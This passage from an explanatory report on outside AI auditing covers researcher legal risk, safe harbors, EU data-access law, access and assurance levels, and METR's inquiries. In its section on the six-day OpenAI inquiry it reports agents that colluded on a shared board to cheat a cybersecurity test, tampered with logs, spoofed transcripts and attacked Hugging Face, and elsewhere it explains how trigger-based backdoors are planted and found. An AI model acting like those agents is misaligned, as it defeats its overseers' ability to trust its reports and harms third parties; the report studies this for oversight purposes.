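X had less success against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed X's complaint in May 2024. According to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*, he ruled that X had to show how the scraping had harmed it, even if Bright Data had broken X's terms. He also held that the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law claims of this kind. Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* describes this as a potentially significant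 problem for companies that rely on their terms to stop scraping. Alsup left open other complaints, such as one alleging that a scraper had fraudulently reached non-public data and damaged the platform's infrastructure.

*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* is closer to AI auditing. CCDH, the campaign group that later counted Grok's images, had scraped posts from X to study hate speech there. In 2023, X sued for breach of its terms and claimed the research had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. Federal judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, and X appealed.

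According to the NYU Engelberg Center, a brief supporting CCDH argues that X was using its terms to get around the high bar for defamation. A company that sues for defamation generally has to show that the critic said something false. This requirement protects critics much less if the company can instead sue for breach of contract and recover the money it lost because of a true report. X replied, as quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), that it brought ordinary contract claims for economic damages and never claimed defamation. In ordinary contract cases, a party that breaks an agreement can owe damages even if everything it said was true.

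The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on September 30, 2026, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also supported CCDH, lists the case as awaiting a decision. The judges sounded skeptical of X, though they may still rule in its favor. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one questioned the claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information. Even if X loses, CCDH will have defended itself for more than three years, and a smaller group might have given up the research.

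### Safe harbors

A safe harbor removes some of this risk in advance, and Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it tries not to suspend their accounts and reinstates any it suspends by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers so that the company doesn't choose who evaluates it.

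Bad actors might pose as researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who publishes a dangerous exploit immediately or collects other users' data loses the protection. But a company may still have to decide whether to suspend an account without yet knowing what the user intends.

Some developers already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. No company can promise immunity from criminal prosecution, so a tester who generates illegal images would still need the government to grant protection.

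HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programs in which organizations invite outsiders to find flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. An organization that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorized and refrain from legal action over it
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the research
- support the researcher if a third party sues over authorized work

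HackerOne's guidance adds that the organization should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and that it may not withdraw protection retroactively. This answers one of Longpre and colleagues' main complaints, but the announcement doesn't mention another, account suspensions.

The safe harbor binds only the organizations that adopt it, and only for systems they own or control. If the pharmacy from the earlier example adopted it, a tester would have the pharmacy's promise about its chatbot, but no promise from the developer of the underlying model. Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change the scope of an organization's program, which could still exclude its chatbot.

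HackerOne named no adopters when it announced its AI safe harbor. It named Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, Uber and others as customers, but each customer has to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas the older one for traditional security research is on by default in new programs. Programs that have opted in display a badge, which a tester should look for before relying on the safe harbor.

### Article 40 and the fine against X

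The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires some companies to give researchers data. Article 40 applies to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible" in the service's interface, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers apply through national regulators for internal data.

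The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for the public route. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections. They don't need a university post. Marsh and Seiling report that the Commission rejected X's view that researchers must be based in the EU.

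In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first such penalty under the Act. Of that, €40 million concerned researchers' access. The Commission found that a contractual ban on collecting public data was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". On Marsh and Seiling's reading, qualified researchers may scrape without asking permission first, although X could block them until they show that they qualify.

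Researchers can also go to court themselves. In February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian election. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for the organizations that brought the case, stress in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the court let the group sue in Germany instead of Ireland, where X has its European base and lawsuits are expensive. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue, so this route favors researchers who have lawyers ready.

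X has since promised to provide free access and to remove from its terms the ban on scraping by eligible researchers. It has six months from July to do so, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). An advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X has promised to drop only the contractual ban, so it might still block scrapers by technical means.

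X is also challenging the fine in court, and in September the United States asked to intervene on its side. The EU replied that it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

### Does Article 40 reach chatbots?

Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act partly covers a few AI systems. It should cover Grok's public replies on X, which are public data on a designated platform. The Commission's position is that the Act does not cover the standalone Grok app, where AI Forensics found the most explicit images.

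On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these obligations cover the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. But most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, and it is unsettled whether the chat function counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess.

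Even full coverage would help less than it did with X, because ChatGPT conversations aren't public. Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to whatever is publicly accessible in the interface. That might include an answer anyone could get by typing the same question, but surely not another person's chat history. A researcher who wants to study real use would therefore need the slower route through regulators or donated conversations.

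Article 40 does not cover a chatbot that is neither designated nor built into a designated service. Researchers can more easily get data on AI features inside a designated service. AlgorithmWatch, for example, is using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

### The users' consent

A developer that opens its logs to an auditor agrees only for itself. Users may have told the chatbot about an illness, a debt or an affair, and they have their own claim to decide who reads about it. The three premises don't override that claim, because a user can have good reason to keep a conversation private even when an output affects the public and the company would be wrong to hide it.

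Public posts raise the fewest problems, but some remain. Daphne Keller, in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), notes that the median YouTube video has 39 views and that many people post "publicly" for a handful of friends. Others delete posts after a researcher has copied them. Keller would still treat most of this material as accessible and protect users through limits on each project, such as discarding names or blurring images. Excluding whole categories of data instead would let people who spread abuse escape study by deleting their posts. The Grok images raised an additional problem because the people pictured had not agreed to the images or their publication.

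People who donate their chats have at least agreed to share them. But if the pharmacy's customer donates a conversation about her mother's painkillers, she also shares facts about her mother. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare disease and a small town can together identify someone. Removing other people's details as well protects them better, but auditors then lose some of the context that explains a bad answer.

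Intercepting traffic is the hardest kind of observation to justify. Chatbot traffic is normally encrypted, so an interceptor usually needs software on the user's device or control over a workplace network. American federal law generally permits interception if one party to a communication consents, while California and some other states require everyone's consent. EU law generally prohibits interception without the users' consent unless a statute authorizes it. Users who agree beforehand are in effect donating their data, but an auditor that doesn't ask intrudes on their privacy much as people fear the developer will.

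| Source | Who has agreed | Who may not have agreed | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | The author, to publication | People in the pictures; authors who expected few readers | Discard names and respect deletions where possible |
| Donated chats | The donor | People the donor wrote about | Delete their details before collection |
| Intercepted traffic | Perhaps an employer or network owner | The user and anyone she mentions | Ask the user first |

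### Monitoring within a signed scope

Consent to monitoring is worth little if the monitor can later look for something else. A company might accept checks for weapons-making and have no way of noticing that the monitor had also started looking for its business plans. A 2026 proposal, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, tries to solve this with cryptography and secure hardware. It works like this:

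1. The monitor and the monitored party write a plan that sets out what the monitor may look for, and both sign it digitally.
2. An open-source language model serves as the classifier, so either side can examine it.
3. The classifier runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.
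4. The classifier evaluates only the questions in the plan. Any change to the plan needs new signatures from both parties.

The protocol is mainly applied to business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. The developer still wants to know about misuse. The protocol gives it the monitoring results it needs and lets the customer verify that nobody used the system to ask anything else.

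Under the protocol, both sides still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken environments of this kind before. An attestation proves only which program ran, so the classifier can stay within scope and still flag a harmless conversation. In the proposal's main application, the developer and its business customer sign, so the pharmacy could give permission without the agreement of the woman asking about painkillers.

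An independent auditor could in principle take the monitor's place. The auditor would then learn, for example, how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in private conversations, without having to read or keep any of them. No method based on public posts can do this. But the monitored company must sign the plan, and it could refuse to sign any plan that included a question whose answer it feared.

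## Inspection that the developer or the law must grant

An auditor that wants more access than an ordinary customer has must ask the developer, which can refuse unless a law or a code it has signed requires it to agree. The auditor might ask for access to the model itself, to related documents and the people who work on it, or to both. Each kind of access reveals faults that the auditor would probably miss otherwise.

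### Three ways into the model

Black-box access lets an auditor send prompts and read replies. Any customer can do that, but Charnock and colleagues describe a broader version for evaluators before a model's release. The developer can switch off the safety filters, supply a helpful-only version of the model, or show the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model generates before its answer. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot always refuses to explain how to forge a prescription. A customer can't tell whether the model is incapable of explaining it or a filter is blocking the answer. An auditor can quickly find out by turning the filter off. If the model then explains it, the pharmacy is relying entirely on the filter to block such answers.

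Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The auditor might read the probability of each possible next token, see the safety filters' outputs, or fine-tune the model on its own examples. This helps with faults that are too rare to find by asking. Suppose the model gives a specific dangerous sentence about dosage in one reply out of 5,000. An auditor that asks the question 1,000 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing that sentence (0.9998^1000 ≈ 0.82). With access to the probabilities, the auditor can feed the model the sentence one token at a time and multiply the probabilities to get the chance of the whole sentence. But the auditor has to know which sentence to check, and there are many ways to word bad advice.

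White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, activations and gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to the input or the internal state would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output. This helps auditors find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. If someone had trained the pharmacy's model to recommend triple doses whenever a prompt contained a certain product code, an auditor could send millions of prompts without ever including that code. Token probabilities wouldn't help much, since they would look normal until the code appeared. With gradients, the auditor can search for inputs that push the model toward the dangerous advice. The search can still fail, but it is much better than guessing. Charnock and colleagues write that backdoors are very hard to detect with black-box access, even for an evaluator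 with the full training data.

A developer can allow some white-box tests without handing over the model. The auditor's programs send requests to the developer's servers through an interface called an API, and the weights stay on those servers.

### Documents and staff

What a company knows about its own model falls outside all the box levels. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. The information includes documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), summarize Casper and colleagues' argument that an auditor who doesn't know how a model was designed may misidentify what caused an output.

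For example, an auditor might find that the pharmacy's chatbot gives outdated doses for one brand of painkiller and blame the model's training. The system's documentation could show that the chatbot was copying an old leaflet from the pharmacy's database, which the auditor could not have learned even from the model's weights.

Companies can share very different amounts of this information. At the low end of Charnock and colleagues' scale, a developer only answers yes or no to questions about its internal tests. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the high end, the evaluator gets the full reports and transcripts and can check such a statement for itself. Charnock and colleagues also argue that neither documents nor access to the model can replace the other.

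### Why black-box evidence comes first

There is a good case that every audit needs black-box evidence. A system harms people through its outputs, so a worrying pattern in its activations means little until someone connects it to behavior. Another team can repeat a black-box test without learning the developer's secrets. The same test also works on any model, however its developer built it, which makes it easier to compare companies.

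The evidence for white-box methods is also limited. Charnock and colleagues find that these methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behavior, but the research they cite used open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

This is consistent with the claim by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is insufficient, since it can still be necessary. An auditor who had the weights but never tested the running system would be like a mechanic who had studied a car's engine but never driven the car. Brundage and colleagues accordingly treat API access with generous request limits as the minimum for auditing a model, and add deeper access for greater confidence.

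### Access levels and assurance levels

In January 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers published scales for outside inspection (Casper is an author of both papers). Charnock and colleagues grade what the evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues grade how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues' three access levels combine access to the model with information about it:

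| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought and filters that can be switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
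| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

The required time is much longer than evaluators have usually had. Two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. Extra documents are of limited use in so short a time because evaluators can't read them all. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version rather different from the one tested.

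The labels are not yet standard. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels as Charnock and colleagues, but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2 rather than AL1. Brundage and colleagues count access to logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) as black-box, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box. A company that announces "AL2 access" should therefore list what it gave auditors.

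Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) address the problem that an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. The auditor may have seen the best-behaved of the company's many models, the company may loosen a filter after the audit, or it may have a secure product but protect the underlying weights poorly. An auditor with AL3 access to a single model could miss all of this. Higher assurance levels therefore require more time and a wider view of the company as well as deeper access.

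| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
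| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

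Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses. They also based their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 on the assumption that companies and funders would soon invest heavily in the necessary tools. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which gives them a professional interest in more auditing but also unusual knowledge of what it involves.

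The biggest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company tells it. It would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the rules for releasing the model. It also compares the audited model statistically with the deployed one, much as Model Equality Testing compares a service with published weights. These checks would catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they could still miss deliberate deception by a determined company.

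At AAL-3, an auditor watches training runs and major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification, with surprise inspections, several independent teams and destructive tests of hardware samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

### No level gives power over the live system

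At AL3, as with white-box access generally, the auditor changes only a test copy. AAL-3 gives the auditor "authority to examine any area of concern", but that authority does not extend to stopping what the auditor examines.

AAL-4 comes closest to giving inspectors real power over the company, since they could arrive at short notice and take hardware apart, but they could not block any reply to a customer.

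An auditor does control its own conclusion. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level if the company made a major change. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly. These measures could hurt a company whose customers or insurers insist on a valid certificate, but the chatbot would keep working as before for everyone else.

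### What the EU Code and Illinois require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and test them against attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how its signatories will do so. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal components and to versions of the model without safeguards.

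Charnock and colleagues, who went through the Code's provisions on access, list several more specific terms:

- For monitoring after release, outside evaluators must get the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures, together with their chains of thought.
- Evaluators must assess how well safeguards work, including under deliberate attack.
- Evaluation teams must get the model's specification, system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate to the risk and the method.
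- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

The Code describes three standards that could count as "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Even following best practice does not guarantee compliance. Charnock and colleagues match the three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation and they expect it to need revision. They also infer that evaluators should get unsafeguarded versions before release, on the grounds that the Code requires this after release and the security risk is about the same. The inference is sensible, though a company could dispute it.

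In practice, evaluators can get less time than the Code's 20 days. METR (2026), for example, had API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before the model's release. METR called its assessment preliminary and based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. An evaluation that relies so heavily on the company's information looks like AAL-1 at most in Brundage and colleagues' terms.

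Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US state law to do so. How much these audits reveal will depend heavily on what the auditors can see. An audit limited to a few weeks of API access and documents chosen by the company would miss most of the faults in the AAL-1 row of the table.

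### The security risks of letting auditors in

Developers have a serious reason to limit access, since anyone who steals an auditor's password can reach whatever the auditor can. In a May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access are the most dangerous. The report followed three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

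The report's main product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. (The number of kinds of access is six in one part of the text, seven in another, and eight in the matrix.) The harms include theft of the model, tampering with it, getting past its safeguards, accidental leaks, and access that continues after it should have ended. "High" means the access is a primary way to cause the harm, which would be much more difficult without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little.

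Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to model internals carries the highest risk. Someone with this access could insert a backdoor, remove the safety training, or steal a version of the model that already lacks it. Four of the seven risk ratings for write access are high, and no other kind of access has more than two high ratings. Read access to the internals is rated high for theft and accidental leaks.

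According to the report, asking the model questions and seeing evaluation results carry the lowest overall risk, but neither is harmless. Ordinary queries are rated high for the risk of getting past safeguards, and a competitor can use large numbers of them to train an imitation of the model. Access to configuration, such as system prompts, looks at least as safe, because its row in the matrix is the only one without a "high" rating.

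The matrix has only one row for write access, although changing a test copy is much less dangerous than changing the live model. The developer can remove a backdoor in a test copy by deleting the copy, but a stolen test copy stays dangerous. So the row's high rating is a strong argument against letting auditors change live weights, but a weaker one against letting them fine-tune a copy on the developer's servers.

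The report's safeguards mostly come from ordinary cybersecurity:

- Auditors work with the weights inside secure hardware or in environments from which they can't export files, and fine-tune models only in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer.
- Each auditor gets only the access that its evaluation needs, and the developer logs the sessions.
- Logins require a second form of identification, such as a hardware key, and expire automatically when the evaluation ends.
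- Contracts require auditors to destroy data afterwards, report breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

The developer is responsible for the technical measures and shares most of the others with the auditor. None of these measures is unusual, but they take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues identify as the other main obstacle to wider access.

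Google, which develops the Gemini models, supported the project, and people from frontier AI companies took part in the workshops. Google would benefit if policymakers came to see outside access as dangerous. The report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. It argues against blanket restrictions and for common rules that would make access easier to grant, so it doesn't read like a developer's excuse for refusing access.

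The weakness of the evidence is a stronger reason for caution. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive", some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real examples did not involve auditors. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That incident is evidence of the risk of sending out copies, but much weaker evidence about auditors who work on the company's own machines.

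### Six days at OpenAI

METR carried out two large investigations of this kind in 2026. The first was a six-day inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face hack. Two of the three investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR was not paid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The investigators examined the agents' messages and transcripts of what individual agents had done. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had posted more than 70,000 messages on a shared board.

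METR found from the records that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked.

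METR stated that, apart from places marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, while METR says it focused "mostly" on those days. Readers have to rely largely on OpenAI's own 37-page account for what happened before and afterwards. A company that sets the dates can keep an auditor from examining an embarrassing period without redacting anything, although nothing published suggests that OpenAI did so.

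According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. The system under investigation had interfered with the evidence, whereas auditors usually worry that a company will falsify its records. An auditor in this position needs a second source that the agents could not access, such as a separate log of network traffic.

The finding about motive is less certain than the counts, because the agents' messages to each other may not fully explain what they did. Rerunning the models under slightly different conditions would be a better test of motive.

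### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second investigation was longer and broader, and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, the number of employees and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

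Anthropic called this "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator because they can't see all the evidence themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR a good deal. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a description of how a company doubled its pace could help rivals do the same, but it also applies to the evidence that outsiders would most want to check.

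The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are.

METR was also free to share its main conclusions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Its most concrete evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

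| How METR measured the speed-up | Result, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same data, analyzed in other ways | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, the headline figure depends partly on choices about the data. METR also guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) lists another central conclusion, that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

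Eleven weeks of access did not remove the uncertainty, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers could interpret much of the redacted evidence in more than one way. If Anthropic had published all of it, outsiders would probably have disagreed about it too, but they could at least have argued about the same facts.

Anthropic published a risk report in August and showed METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

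The public sentence was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Exposing this required someone who could read both versions and was free to describe the difference, since no test of the model would have revealed it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about the warning signs, and thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

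The terms had been weaker for METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, while the longer assessment was under way. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers of the summary know that METR endorsed it, but can't tell what Anthropic changed.

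## Reporting findings without power over the system

An auditor that finds a fault usually has to persuade someone else to fix it. Suppose an auditor discovers that the pharmacy's chatbot tells customers they can safely take twice the recommended dose of a painkiller. The auditor has up to four ways to put pressure on the pharmacy or the developer:

- It can publish the finding. Customers, journalists and regulators then hear about it, and the pharmacy may lose business. A company whose customers don't care, or have nowhere else to go, can wait for the story to pass.
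- It can tell the company privately and set a date for publication. The company gets time to prepare a fix and a reason to hurry. It can still let the date pass, and the auditor may hesitate to publish if the details would help people misuse the system.
- It can send a flag that the company must consider before other complaints, if a law gives it that right. The company has to look, but it may decide that nothing is wrong.
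- It can refuse to endorse the company's claims. This hurts if customers, insurers or a regulator insist on an endorsement. Otherwise the company can do without one or look for a more agreeable auditor.

### How publicity changed face-analysis products

Some of the best evidence on publishing audit findings concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of such software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. They used photos of members of parliament, with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. All three products made by far the most errors on darker-skinned women.

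The test needed only the access any paying customer had. On December 19, 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The findings became public, with names, 52 days later.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did worst and best.

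| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If the count starts from the private notice, none came out before the findings were public.

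The re-audit can't rule out that the companies named in *Gender Shades* would have updated their products anyway. There is some evidence that the audit influenced them. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned it when they released their updates, and the biggest improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. But nobody had tested the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because Raji and Buolamwini chose it partly for its public response to the original study, which means the publicity had reached it as well. The re-audit also covered only five companies, none of them picked at random.

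A later test makes the causal claim more plausible but narrower. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities. Auditors had already publicly criticized Microsoft and Amazon for errors in guessing sex, and their gaps on that task were 0.25 and 0.5 points. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points. Amazon therefore seems to have caught up after the public criticism, although its earlier test used different photos.

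On estimating age, however, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Clarifai had a smaller gap, at 11 points, but got the age right only 55% of the time, even with a margin of eight years. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. If the pharmacy responded the same way, it would correct the answer about painkillers and leave equally bad answers about sleeping pills.

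Companies can also answer a published test with one of their own. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its replication of *Gender Shades*, while the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only its software's predictions with at least 99% confidence.

### Private disclosure and flaw reports

Software security researchers have long told companies about flaws privately before publishing them. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given the companies responsible 90 days to fix them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and co-authors, several of whom had worked on the safe-harbor proposal, argued that AI needs a similar system. They proposed standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for the people who submit them, disclosure programs through which AI companies would accept reports of many kinds of flaws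 and legally protect researchers, and a shared way to send reports to everyone a flaw affects.

The last proposal matters because many flaws involve more than one company. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others, and the painkiller advice could come from the developer's model, the pharmacy's instructions or both. If a researcher reports the advice only to the developer or only to the pharmacy, the other may not find out about it.

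Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting system along these lines after comparing 12 existing ones. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It doesn't need to have hurt anyone yet, so the painkiller advice would count before a customer followed it. Once someone had come to harm, it would also be an incident. A report goes through these main stages:

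1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and goes no further, since merely possessing the evidence can be a crime.
2. The reporter describes the flaw and the affected system. Only six fields are compulsory, but a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. The earlier answers determine which questions appear.
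3. The form shows the relevant company policies, so that the reporter can point to the rule the system broke.
4. It suggests who should receive the report, such as developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents.
5. The reporter downloads the report, or sends it to as many of these recipients as he or she likes in one go.

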